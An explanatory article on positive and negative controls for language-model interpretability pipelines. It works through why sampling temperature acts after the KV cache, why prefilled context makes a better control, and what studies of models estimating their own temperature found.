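# Positive controls for interpretability pipelines: choosing a known difference and reading a failed control

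## What a positive control tests, and the stages of computation in a language model

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. In a language model, researchers mostly study activations, the numbers the model computes for each piece of text as it predicts the next piece. A typical study compares two conditions. The researcher runs the model under both, records the activations, reduces them to a manageable size, and feeds the result to a classifier or a statistical test. This sequence of steps is called a pipeline. The last step is often a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from the activations. If the probe can tell the conditions apart on examples it wasn't trained on, the activations differ in some way it can use.

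When a probe can't tell two kinds of answers apart, its score doesn't show why. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's internals differ between sincere and deceptive answers, and the probe gets 51% right where guessing would get 50%. There may be no difference, or there may be a large one that the probe missed because the researcher recorded the wrong layer, averaged over so many tokens that the difference was lost, or trained the probe on too little data.

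A positive control is a condition in which the researcher knows in advance that a difference exists. The pipeline has to detect that difference before its failure to find another can count as evidence that the other is absent. Positive controls are routine in laboratory science, but most work applying them to the internals of language models is in preprints from 2026, few of which have been replicated.

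Two papers show why positive controls are needed. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes six measurement failures from a single research programme on refusal and moral judgement in language models. Each failure produced a plausible number instead of an error message, and each looked like a finding at first. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), which comes from outside interpretability, tests whether the format of a written theory affects the code that a language model builds from it. Its main comparison came out null. The researchers ruled out two ways their apparatus could have produced a spurious null, but conceded that they had run no positive control and so had "no measured floor on what this instrument could have found".

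### Controls in a laboratory assay

The COVID-19 test kit from the CDC, the American public health agency, shows how controls work in practice. Two of its reagent mixes, N1 and N2, target a gene of the virus. A third, RP, targets a human gene, which any properly taken swab should contain. The kit also includes harmless material that must test positive with all three mixes.

*Singleplex, multiplex and pooled sample real-time RT-PCR assays for detection of SARS-CoV-2* describes how one laboratory read its runs under similar rules. The machine copies genetic material in cycles until there is enough to detect. The positive control had to show a signal for all three targets (N1 and N2 from the virus, and the human gene RP) within 38 cycles, and a blank sample had to show none. If either control failed, the laboratory could not interpret any swab in the run. In a valid run, a swab with no N1 or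 N2 signal was reported as "not detected" if RP gave a clear signal and "invalid" if it did not. Both swabs gave the same reading for the virus, but only the one with the RP signal was evidence that the virus was absent.

The blank in this example is a negative control, a condition with no relevant difference. It is used to check that the pipeline does not report one.

Controls can also be specific to a step. *Bacterial and Viral Pathogens with One Health Relevance in Invasive Raccoons* describes separate blanks for the isolation of genetic material, for the water and, in some assays, for the reagent mix, so that the researchers could tell at which step contamination got in. As a positive control, they also added a known piece of RNA to every sample during RNA extraction. If neither that RNA nor the pathogen appeared, they concluded that the extraction or the copying had failed, which made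 the negative result invalid. If the pathogen appeared, they accepted the positive result even without the added RNA, because a heavy infection can crowd it out.

Other laboratories are stricter. In *Method development and clinical validation of LAMP-CRISPR/Cas12a for rapid detection*, a paper on a test for respiratory infections in children, the data are invalid if the positive control gives no signal, and the sample is re-extracted. A signal in both the blank and the sample suggests contamination. For an interpretability pipeline, the four combinations can be read as follows.

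| | Negative control passes (no difference reported) | Negative control fails (a difference reported) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive control passes (known difference found) | A detection counts as evidence of a difference. A null counts as evidence against differences as large as the control's that act in the same place. | A detection may be an artefact, and so may the positive control's own pass. The artefact has to go before anything else can be read. |
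| Positive control fails (known difference missed) | A null carries no weight. A detection may still stand, but someone has to explain why the pipeline missed the control. | Neither a detection nor a null means anything. |

The top left cell carries two restrictions. The first is on size, because a pipeline that detects a large difference may still miss a small one. For this reason, laboratories run some controls at two or more concentrations, as the research-design framework *RIPOSTE* describes, and some interpretability researchers plant signals of graded strength. The second restriction, to differences that "act in the same place", is less familiar from laboratory work and depends on how a language model produces text.

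### One step of generation

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it turns every token so far into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2, several thousand in larger models). That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The layers run in a fixed order, and each layer can read what all the earlier ones added.

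Most of a layer's computation happens separately at each position, but attention brings in information from earlier positions, never from later ones. For attention, each layer also computes a key vector and a value vector from the residual stream at every position. The key helps determine how much weight later positions give to this one, and the value is what they receive from it. The model stores the keys and values in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step, so the cache holds a layer-by-layer record of every token processed so far.

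After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. Up to this point nothing is random in principle. The sampling software then divides the logits by a number called the temperature, *T*, and turns the results into probabilities. For a token *i* with logit *z*:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

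With only two candidate tokens, whose logits are 2 and 0, the token with the higher logit has a probability of 88% at a temperature of 1. With the same logits, its probability is 73% at a temperature of 2 and 98% at 0.5.

The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The model computes a residual stream, keys and values for that token only at the next step, when it processes the token as input like any other. Anything that happens after the logits can affect the model's later computation only through the appended token.

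From this order follows a rule about controls: a pipeline can detect a manipulation only at the stage where it acts or at stages that its effect reaches. Suppose a researcher adds a vector to the output of layer 10 at the fiftieth token. Nothing changes at the first 49 tokens, since attention never looks ahead. Nothing changes in the first nine layers at the fiftieth token either, because they have already done their work. From layer 11 onwards the residual stream, keys and values at that token do change, and later tokens pick up the change through attention. If the logits shift enough for the software to draw a different token, then the next step differs from its first layer up. A probe on layer 5 at the fiftieth token would miss all of this, however large the added vector and however good the probe. (Sampling temperature, which acts only once every layer has finished, is an extreme case.)

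A failed positive control for an interpretability pipeline is ambiguous in a way that a failed laboratory control usually isn't. The pipeline may be broken, or it may work but measure at a place the known difference never passed through. Mistaking a working pipeline for a broken one leads someone to discard it, but the opposite mistake is worse because it keeps a broken pipeline in use.

The rule gives only a necessary condition, because a probe can miss an effect that has reached the right layer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which proposes standards of evidence for claims about how models explain their own answers, lists several ways this can happen: the information may be in a different subspace from the one tested, in a nonlinear form, or in components that nobody examined. It recommends describing a negative result only as "not established". This is a sound default, but a positive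 control that acts at the same stage as the effect in question, and at a similar strength, allows a researcher to draw a stronger conclusion.

### Chance and statistical power

Even a well-placed control can fail by chance when the test set is small. The chance level is the score expected from guessing, which is 50% when the test items split evenly between two conditions and higher when they don't. If four in five items come from one condition, a probe that always predicts that condition scores 80% without learning anything about activations.

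On 20 balanced test items, a guesser gets 14 or more right about 5.8% of the time and 15 or more about 2.1% of the time, so a one-sided test at the conventional 5% level requires 15 correct. A working probe with a true accuracy of 70% gets 15 or more right only about 42% of the time, so more often than not the researcher would report that it found nothing.

That 42% is the statistical power of the test, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. With 100 items the threshold is 59 correct, and the same probe reaches it about 99% of the time. Weaker effects need more items. A probe with a true accuracy of 60% reaches the threshold about 13% of the time with 20 items and 62% of the time with 100. All of these figures assume that the items are independent, so they don't apply to a hundred tokens from the same three conversations.

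Too little training data does similar damage and is harder to spot. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained linear probes to predict a model's loss on each token, which measures how poorly the model predicted the token that came next. The score was a correlation, with anything up to 0.15 treated as no usable signal. On Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a small open model, it stayed at about 0.15 for training sets of 150 to 450 tokens per dimension of the residual stream. It rose to 0.215 at 600 tokens per dimension and 0.248 at 1,000. With the smallest training set, the results varied little between random starts (a standard deviation of 0.005), but this showed only that the probes agreed with one another, and under-trained probes can agree closely.

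### Checking a detection

A pipeline that reports differences everywhere will pass every positive control, and negative controls exist to catch it. The best-known negative control for probes comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which was motivated by the worry that a flexible probe might learn a task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to label parts of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe was slightly more accurate on the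 real task, but it could have earned more of its score by memorising. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other.

Selectivity is still standard, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as the remedy for probes with too much capacity, but it has known weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task looks nothing like language, since a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but gets one fixed label in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it the least selective of those compared. Other evidence in the same paper suggested it was the most selective. The paper traced the conflict to the assumption that the model's representations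 cannot encode random labels, so that all accuracy on the control task comes from the probe. That assumption is doubtful because representations do encode the identity of the word.

A negative control works better when it targets a particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well using only the position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. Probe scores range from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect prediction. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other.

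Passing such a test does not establish what the probe has detected. In Carmichael's data from the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, the raw correlation between a probe's score and the loss on each token was 0.514. Much of this correlation reflected the model's confidence, which anyone can measure from the output alone. After a correction for the highest probability the model gave to any token and for the overall size of the activations, the correlation fell to 0.289. The entire drop came from correcting for confidence; activation size made no difference. Across 14 models, the same correction removed 60.3% of the raw correlation on average, ranging from 43.8% for GPT-2 to 75.8%. Random labels would not have exposed the problem, because the probe was detecting something real, even though much of it was already available from the output. These percentages apply to probes that predict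 loss, where confidence is an obvious confounder. A probe for grammar or deception might lose much less, or it might lose more, and finding out would require the correction.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) finds a similar problem in work with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers often name a feature after the concept on which it is most active. The paper's test accepted a feature if the named concept was more than four times as common where the feature was active as it was overall. The test rejected all 16 of the fake features that served as negative controls. The researchers then removed accepted features from the model one at a time and checked whether this hurt its predictions of the named concept more than its other predictions. It did for 45% of the features, compared with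 0.5% of comparison features matched for activity. The names clearly carry some information, but more than half of them lacked this causal support. Some of those names could still be correct if the removal test isn't sensitive enough, and the researchers ran positive controls on that test as well.

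## Sampling temperature: detected in the logits, missed in the KV cache

Sampling temperature acts only after a model's last layer, so a sound pipeline that measures earlier stages can miss it. This limits its use as a positive control, even though researchers can easily set it to an exact value and it visibly alters what the model writes.

That may be what happened in an experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta. An author using the name luxia described it in *Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content*, posted on the forum LessWrong by March 2026. Luxia wanted to know whether a model's internals carry a signal about how it processes a text, separate from the text's subject. The post is not peer-reviewed, and luxia acknowledges that all its results come from one model and small samples.

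### Luxia's pipeline and its three runs

While the model writes, the pipeline computes four groups of features:

- logit statistics, such as the probability of the top-ranked token and the entropy of the next-token distribution (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the candidates);
- attention routing, which captures how information moves between token positions;
- KV cache dynamics, which track how the stored keys and values change as the text grows;
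- a projection of the residual stream onto the directions along which it varies most.

A random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees, then predicts the condition from these features.

The main experiments used five "modes" of reasoning as conditions. In each, a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) told the model how to reason about a simple topic, such as how to ride a bike. Guessing would score 20%, and luxia always tested the classifier on topics that were not in its training data. To check how well the mode could be identified from the text alone, luxia also had Claude Opus 4.6, a far more capable model from Anthropic, read the finished texts and name the mode.

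| Run | Modes | Classifier | Opus 4.6, reading the text | Single feature groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | analytical, creative, uncertain, confident, emotional | 76% | 60% | logits 57%, attention 48%, KV 41% |
| 2 | structured, associative, deliberative, compressed, pedagogical | 93% | 91% | – |
| 3 | linear, analogical, Socratic, contrastive, dialectical | about 70% | 28% on Socratic texts | KV 64%, logits near chance |

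An obvious weakness of the first two runs was that some modes changed the look of the text. Opus recognised every analytical and every creative text in the first run, and headings and other formatting helped it do almost as well as the classifier in the second. For the third run, luxia told the model to write flowing paragraphs in every mode. The KV features now mattered most. Removing them lowered the classifier's score by 11 percentage points, while removing the logit statistics lowered it by only 1.

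The words still revealed a lot about the mode, since a classifier that used only word counts scored 68% in the third run, within 2 points of the one that used the model's internals. Luxia responded with a small neural network that learned to group texts by mode. It reached 78% on new topics with the internal features and only 14% with word counts. But the word-count version scored 86 points higher on its training texts, so it must have got all of them right. It had memorised them, so its low score on new topics doesn't refute the 68% that a simpler classifier reached on the same kind of data.

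Luxia also varied only the temperature, comparing texts generated at 0.3 and 0.9. The logit statistics separated the two with 90% accuracy, while the KV features did no better than chance. The third run had the opposite result, with the KV features outperforming the logit statistics, which did badly.

Luxia calls the reversal a double dissociation. The term comes from neuropsychology, where one patient may lose the ability to speak but still understand speech, while another may speak but no longer understand it. Researchers take such pairs as evidence that the two abilities depend on separate systems, and luxia likewise concludes that the feature groups are "functionally independent systems".

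Luxia does not present the temperature comparison as a positive control, so reading it as one is an interpretation. It still fits the definition, because the difference was known in advance, and the pipeline detected it in the logits but missed it in the KV cache. Taken at face value, the miss would mean that no null result from the KV features is evidence of no difference. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on what temperature does to the cache.

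### What temperature changes at a single step

Suppose that the model has processed a fixed sequence of tokens, *x*. The weights and *x* together determine the residual stream, the keys, the values and the logits *z*. Temperature enters only afterwards, in the formula from the previous section, known as softmax:

$$z = f(x), \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$$

*T* does not appear in *f*, so changing *T* from 0.3 to 0.9 does not affect *z* or anything computed before it. Even a perfect classifier would find no difference in the cache at this step.

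Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) rely on the same property in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*. They add random numbers to a model's logits and note that this changes neither its weights nor its hidden states (the residual stream).

An example with three candidate tokens, whose logits are 2, 1 and 0, shows what does change. Entropy and surprisal are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

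| | *T* = 0.3 | *T* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities used for sampling | 0.96, 0.03, 0.001 | 0.70, 0.23, 0.08 |
| Entropy after scaling | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Entropy of the unscaled distribution | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Mean surprisal of the drawn token, scored on unscaled logits | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The last row depends on surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability, which is higher for less likely tokens. Without temperature scaling, the three tokens have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which give surprisals of 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41. These values are the same at both temperatures, but the software draws each token at a different rate. At 0.3 it nearly always draws the first token, so the average surprisal is 0.44. At 0.9 it draws the other two almost a third of the time, which raises the average to 0.79.

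One token is weak evidence of temperature, because the top-ranked token is the most likely draw at either temperature. Over 200 tokens with these logits, the average surprisal would have a standard deviation of about 0.01 at the lower temperature and 0.04 at the higher one. The two averages differ by 0.34, so their ranges would almost never overlap. Real texts mix easy and hard predictions, which widens the spread, but a pipeline that measures surprisal still has a good chance of detecting temperature from a few paragraphs.

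The derivation also weakens the case for independent systems. The model computes its logits from the residual stream, which takes in information from the cache at every layer, so the logits and the cache can't be independent in the way luxia's conclusion requires. A simpler explanation is that temperature enters after the cache, while a reasoning mode enters before it, through the prompt.

The modes must also have changed the logits, because they produced different words and the sampling software drew every word using the logits. The logit statistics probably score near chance on modes because summaries such as entropy don't capture which tokens were probable. The double dissociation therefore shows that two sets of summaries respond to different manipulations, which is useful to know but a much weaker claim.

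### Scaled and unscaled logits

The meaning of the 90% score for the logit statistics depends on whether the software saved the logits before or after dividing them by the temperature. If it saved them after, the features contain *T* by construction. In the example, the entropy would rise from 0.16 to 0.78 before the software had drawn a single token. A pass would then show that the features reached the classifier intact and that the classifier works, but not whether the pipeline is sensitive to anything the model computes.

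If the software saved the logits before dividing them by the temperature, the entropy for a given prefix is the same at both temperatures. The classifier then has to use the sampled tokens, either by comparing them with the logits, as surprisal does, or by detecting changes in later logits once the texts have diverged. This test is harder, so passing it is stronger evidence that the pipeline works.

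Common tools differ in whether the values they return have already been scaled by temperature. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, for a widely used library for running language models, describes the output named "scores" as processed and the output named "logits" as unprocessed. An answer in the company's forum thread *Obtain raw logits before decoding scaling is applied* confirms that the processing includes temperature. A researcher who uses "scores" by mistake could unknowingly build the temperature difference into the features that are supposed to detect it.

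Other software returns unscaled values by default. In *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025) note that vLLM, a popular program for serving models, and OpenAI's programming interface typically compute the probabilities they return as if the temperature were 1. This helps Moslonka and colleagues because their measure of a model's hesitation stays stable whatever temperature the user picks. But it also removes the easiest way for a pipeline to pass a positive control based on temperature. The default may also change between versions. According to a reply in the vLLM forum thread *Given a completion text for a fixed prompt text, how to calculate*, version 1 returns unscaled values, but vLLM's developers plan to offer scaled ones.

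Luxia does not state whether the pipeline used scaled or unscaled logits. The post says that entropy and the probability of the top-ranked token contributed most to separating confident from uncertain texts in the first run. With scaled logits, either feature could separate temperatures of 0.3 and 0.9 almost by itself. The 90% result might therefore reflect real sensitivity to the model's output, or just the division of the logits by 0.3 or 0.9.

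### How temperature reaches the cache

The derivation covers a single step with a fixed prefix. In a real run, once two texts have different sampled tokens, their keys and values differ from that position on.

The two texts diverge quickly. With the logits in the example, runs at temperatures 0.3 and 0.9 have a 32% chance of drawing different tokens at any given step. If that chance stayed the same at every step, the texts would diverge within five tokens 86% of the time. By the end of a paragraph, the two caches hold records of different texts, so the derivation alone does not imply that KV features will perform at chance.

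But a classifier needs something that texts at one temperature have in common and texts at the other lack. A difference between two caches is not enough, because two runs at 0.9 also diverge from each other. In the example, they do so with a probability of 46% per step, higher than for runs at different temperatures. The distinguishing properties here would be a greater share of unlikely tokens and more variety from text to text. Neither has to shift the cache in a consistent direction, so features that average over many tokens could easily miss them.

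Changes that begin after the last layer can still have large effects on a model's later output. Dufour and colleagues tested this with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, by generating 1,000 sets of random numbers to add to its logits. They kept the 50 sets that did best on a small number of practice problems and took a majority vote among the resulting answers. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 63.3% to 81.3%. Much of that gain comes from the selection and the voting. Each set of random numbers also stays fixed throughout a text, whereas temperature sampling adds new randomness at every step.

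For temperature itself, there is direct evidence that the text carries the information. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, estimates the temperature of a text from its tokens and the unscaled logits that a model assigns at each position. The method looks for the value of *T* at which the logits of the tokens in the text add up to the total that the model would expect:

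$$\sum_i z_i^{\text{drawn}} = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[z_i \mid T\right]$$

In the three-token example, the expected logit is 1.96 at a temperature of 0.3 and 1.62 at 0.9. If the tokens in a text have an average logit of 1.62, the estimated temperature is therefore 0.9.

Mikhaylovskiy generated ten texts of 200 tokens at each of 25 temperatures between 0.001 and 2.401, using small and medium models including Llama 3.2 3B. For most models, the estimated temperature was close to the true value, with systematic errors at both ends of the range. The errors at the low end occur because, once the software draws the top-ranked token nearly every time, lowering the temperature further produces the same text, and no method can tell the settings apart. Mikhaylovskiy has no explanation for the errors at the high end.

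These texts started from a single random token, with no prompt to constrain them, so they may show the effect of temperature more strongly than luxia's did. The estimates also depended on the estimating model. Models from the Qwen, Llama and granite families estimated the temperatures of one another's texts reasonably well, but for some other pairings the estimated and true values were almost unrelated.

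*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) provides a second line of evidence, using ordinary prompts. It describes a test meant to let customers check whether a company is serving the model it advertises. In one case study, the researchers used mathematics problems and everyday chat requests to compare responses generated at a default temperature of 0.5 with responses generated under other settings. The test detected changed settings more reliably than two standard statistical tests. One of the two models was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is either the model luxia used or a close relative of it.

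Since the cache records every token, a complete copy of it should contain any information about temperature that is in the text. Luxia's KV features, which summarize the cache, scored at chance. Either the summary lost that information, or the test could not have detected it.

### Why the KV features may have failed

There are at least three explanations, and luxia's data don't decide between them.

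One possible explanation for the missed difference in the KV cache is that the control acts at the wrong stage. Temperature affects the cache only through the sampled tokens, and that effect may have been too weak at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.9. Luxia's prompts fixed the topic and style, which left less room for temperature to change the text.

Another possible explanation is that the caches differed systematically, but in a way that luxia's summaries don't register. The features can detect some differences, since they reached 64% on reasoning modes. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) also provides evidence that cache contents can support classification. It reports that features from the KV cache can be used to switch between fast and slow reasoning without storing the residual stream. But a feature that responds to a change in reasoning style can still miss a slight increase in unlikely words.

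The third is sample size. Luxia does not give the number of texts in the temperature comparison, but the third run had 18 Socratic texts, so the numbers elsewhere may be similarly small. As the previous section calculated, a probe with a true accuracy of 70% fails to beat chance more often than not on a 20-item test. The logit result is much less affected, because a guesser gets 18 or more out of 20 right only about once in 5,000 attempts. A small sample can therefore make the failure in the cache nearly worthless as evidence without invalidating the pass in the logits.

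Luxia concedes that poor feature design can explain away almost any negative result in this kind of research. The post's remedy is to register predictions before each experiment. That guards against choosing an explanation after the fact, but it doesn't show which explanation is right. Four further tests would narrow down the possible explanations.

| Test | Result to look for | What would follow |
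|---|---|---|
| Replay identical tokens under both temperature settings | The caches match | Temperature reaches the cache only through the tokens |
| Widen the range, for example to 0.3 and 1.5 | KV features rise above chance | The features can register temperature, but the original difference was too weak for that test |
| Generate many more texts at 0.3 and 0.9 | KV features rise above chance | The original sample was too small |
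| Use a control that acts on the cache | KV features miss it | The features are insensitive, at least to a difference of that kind and size |

Replay is the easiest of these to run. The researcher runs one text through the pipeline twice, with the temperature set to 0.3 and then to 0.9, and forces the same tokens both times. Apart from small rounding errors, the caches have to match. If a classifier still separates them, the pipeline is leaking information about the condition, perhaps through a file name or the order of the runs. Replay would also settle the question about the logits, because if their statistics separate the two settings when the tokens are identical, the software must have scaled them. Replay can't explain a failure in normal generation, because forcing the same tokens removes temperature's indirect effect on the cache.

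Widening the temperature range works better upwards than downwards. In the three-token example, the top-ranked token already has a 96% probability at a temperature of 0.3, so lowering the temperature to zero adds only 4 points. Raising it to 1.5 reduces the probability to 56%. However, high temperatures may also make texts longer or less coherent, and a classifier could then succeed by measuring length. The researcher would need to cut the texts to equal lengths, and even then a pass at 1.5 would not show that the features can detect the smaller difference between 0.3 and 0.9.

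Adding samples is simple as long as each new sample is a separate text. If the KV features reach 58% on 1,000 texts, they contain a temperature signal that the original test was too small to detect. If they stay at 50%, the researcher can rule out all but very small effects on these features, though not on the cache as a whole.

The most informative test would use a control that changes the cache by a known amount. Luxia's reasoning modes come close, because the system prompt puts different keys and values into the cache before the model generates any text. Luxia also ran a prompt-swap test to see whether the features respond to the prompt or to the text that follows. But nobody knows how large the difference between two modes should be, so a score of 64% can't be compared with an expected value.

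Graded prompts improve on this, because a pipeline that responds more as the manipulation gets stronger is more convincing than one that passes at a single setting. *Persona Intensity Produces a Dose-Response Shift in KV-Cache Spectral Shape*, a Zenodo deposit that has not been peer reviewed, varies a persona in five steps, from a neutral baseline to a full character voice, in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It summarises the cache by its singular values, which describe how the cache's variation is spread over directions, and corrects for text length. It reports that this summary shifts with the strength of the persona, though a stronger persona changes the words as well as the cache.

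A researcher can also alter the cache directly instead of through the prompt. *Beyond Speedup* describes KV Cache Steering, which adds vectors to the stored keys and values at each layer in a single intervention. Its inventors use it to control how a model reasons, but it could also serve as a positive control, since the researcher would know the exact location and size of the change.

Until someone runs such tests, luxia's temperature result supports only limited conclusions about the pipeline. If the KV features later failed to separate sincere from deceptive answers, their failure on temperature would not be a good reason to dismiss that null result, because deception might well affect the cache directly. The 90% score of the logit statistics would not be a reason to trust the null result either. Each group of features needs a control that affects the stage those features measure.

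### Asking a model for its own temperature

The same obstacle arises when researchers prompt a model to report its own temperature. No layer receives *T* as an input, so the report can depend on *T* only through the text in the model's context.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, tried this with Google's Gemini models. When asked directly to estimate its temperature, Gemini Pro 1.0 usually answered that it didn't have one. It did better when the prompt asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and then use that sentence to judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, described this as simple and factual, and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding across flood plains and answered "high".

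Comșa and Shanahan argue that a model shows a minimal form of introspection when it infers its sampling temperature from a sentence it has written. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. Here, the temperature affects the sentence, and the model reasons from the sentence to its answer. They say that the model has no direct access to the temperature setting and that the causal link runs through its context. They use the model's answers to illustrate a conceptual argument and did not try to measure accuracy.

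They chose Gemini Pro 1.0 over the newer 1.5 because its outputs varied more across the temperature range. This matters when using temperature as a positive control, because if a model writes much the same thing at every setting, neither a self-report nor a probe on the cache has much evidence of the temperature to use.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, measured how well the procedure works. They asked two GPT-4 models from OpenAI and two newer Gemini models to write a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or a sentence with neither instruction, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). They tested every combination three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2.

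The models' reports depended far more on the request than on the actual temperature. All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. Three of the four also reported high temperatures more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. The models apparently based their reports on how creative the sentence was, which in this experiment depended mostly on the request.

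In a second study, Song and colleagues kept only the sentences generated at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. They compared a model's judgement of its own sentence with judgements by models that saw only the prompt and the sentence. If a model had private access to its temperature, its judgement should have been more accurate than the others. It was not, and none of the judgements was more accurate than a random baseline.

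The result is surprising next to Mikhaylovskiy's, since the gap between the temperatures was wider than luxia's and the text does carry information about temperature. But the two procedures use that information differently. A strange word may appear because the temperature was high or because the user asked for something strange. Surprisal can separate these causes if the calculation includes the prompt, because a model that has been told to be crazy assigns higher logits to crazy words. A model that only considers whether a sentence seems creative mixes them up. Song and colleagues also used a single sentence in each case, while Mikhaylovskiy's texts had 200 tokens. So the failure of the self-reports looks much like the insensitive-features explanation for luxia's cache result, in which the information is present but the procedure can't extract it.

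Later work sometimes overstates the finding. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), which develops a stricter test of self-knowledge in language models, states that an outside model can infer the temperature from the prompt and the text, but the outside models in Song and colleagues' second study did no better than chance. The study does support the narrower point that a model has no advantage over an observer in judging its own temperature. Philosophers call such an advantage privileged access, and the standard example is that a person can tell they are hungry without watching their own behaviour.

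Song and colleagues take their result as evidence against a loose definition of introspection, but leave open whether larger or better models could introspect in the stricter sense. They are right to be cautious, because temperature is a poor positive control for introspection in general. Temperature is set in the sampling software, so a model could have excellent access to everything its layers compute and still fail to identify the temperature. A fairer control would be to change something inside the layers, for instance by adding a known vector to the residual stream, and then ask the model whether it detects a change.

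## Prefilled context: a difference that enters through the tokens

Prefilled context is text that a researcher places in a model's context, often as the start of the model's answer, and that the model did not generate in that run. For a pipeline that measures attention or the KV cache, it is a much better positive control than sampling temperature, because it changes the input to the first layer, while temperature acts after the last. If one answer begins with a prefilled paragraph about whales and another with a paragraph about taxes, their KV caches differ starting at the first changed token, and attention carries the difference to later positions.

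A researcher might also want to compare text the model wrote itself with text that someone inserted. If the tokens are the same in both cases, this comparison can't serve as a positive control, because there is no difference for the pipeline to detect.

### Identical tokens give identical activations

Suppose a model answers a question, and the researcher then starts a new run with the same question and inserts the same answer, token for token. Write *x* with subscript *t* for the token at position *t*, and *h* for the residual stream. Then

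$$h_t^{(0)} = E(x_t), \qquad h_t^{(l)} = F_l\left(h_1^{(l-1)}, \ldots, h_t^{(l-1)}\right)$$

where *E* looks up the token's starting vector and *F* with subscript *l* stands for layer *l*, which can use the current position and earlier ones. Working up from the first layer, everything the model computes at position *t* depends only on the tokens up to *t*.

These formulas do not depend on whether the sampling software or a researcher chose a token. In exact arithmetic, the inserted answer produces the same activations as the original, so the correct score for a probe on "prefilled or self-written" is 50%. The comparison is a good negative control instead, for the same reason as replaying one text at two temperatures.

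The identity holds only if the tokens, their positions and everything before them match, including the formatting tokens that mark whose turn it is. It also assumes that nobody has altered the activations. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)* describes an experiment that deliberately breaks this assumption. The researchers add a concept vector while the model builds the cache for the first turn of a conversation. They stop adding it before they ask in the second turn whether the model detects anything, but the cache still carries a difference that does not appear in the tokens.

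A model performs the same mathematical operations when it generates a text as when it processes the finished text. *DiFR* (2025), a method for checking that a company ran the model it claims to have run, relies on this to recover the activations at every position by feeding the finished text back through the model in one pass.

Models can still sometimes detect inserted text, because it usually differs from what they would have generated. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five open models with 27 to 72 billion parameters answer the same 20 prompts, then ran every model on every answer. Each model's next-token predictions had lower entropy on its own answers than on the other models' answers. The gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models of about 70 billion parameters and close to zero in models of about 2 billion.

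This is a difference between texts, since the entropy would have been the same if another model had produced the same tokens. A researcher can still use "own text or another model's text" as a positive control, but a pass would show only that the pipeline detects differences in the text or in how well the model predicts it. In a model as small as luxia's 3-billion-parameter one, the difference in entropy might be too small to be useful.

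### Rounding error between runs

Computers round after almost every operation, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each sum is rounded back to 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. On a graphics chip, the order can depend on the batch size, which is the number of texts the chip processes together. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He, 2025) identifies this dependence on batch size as the main reason a model's output can vary between runs even at a temperature of zero.

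In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured the effect in three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the median distance between the activations from two runs at the last prompt token, as a percentage of the size of the activations.

| Number format | Shift when only the batch size changes |
|---|---|
| bf16 (16 bits, common when running models) | 0.5% to 1.3% |
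| fp16 (16 bits, finer rounding) | 0.13% to 0.17% |
| fp32 (32 bits) | none in two models, about 0.00005% in the third |

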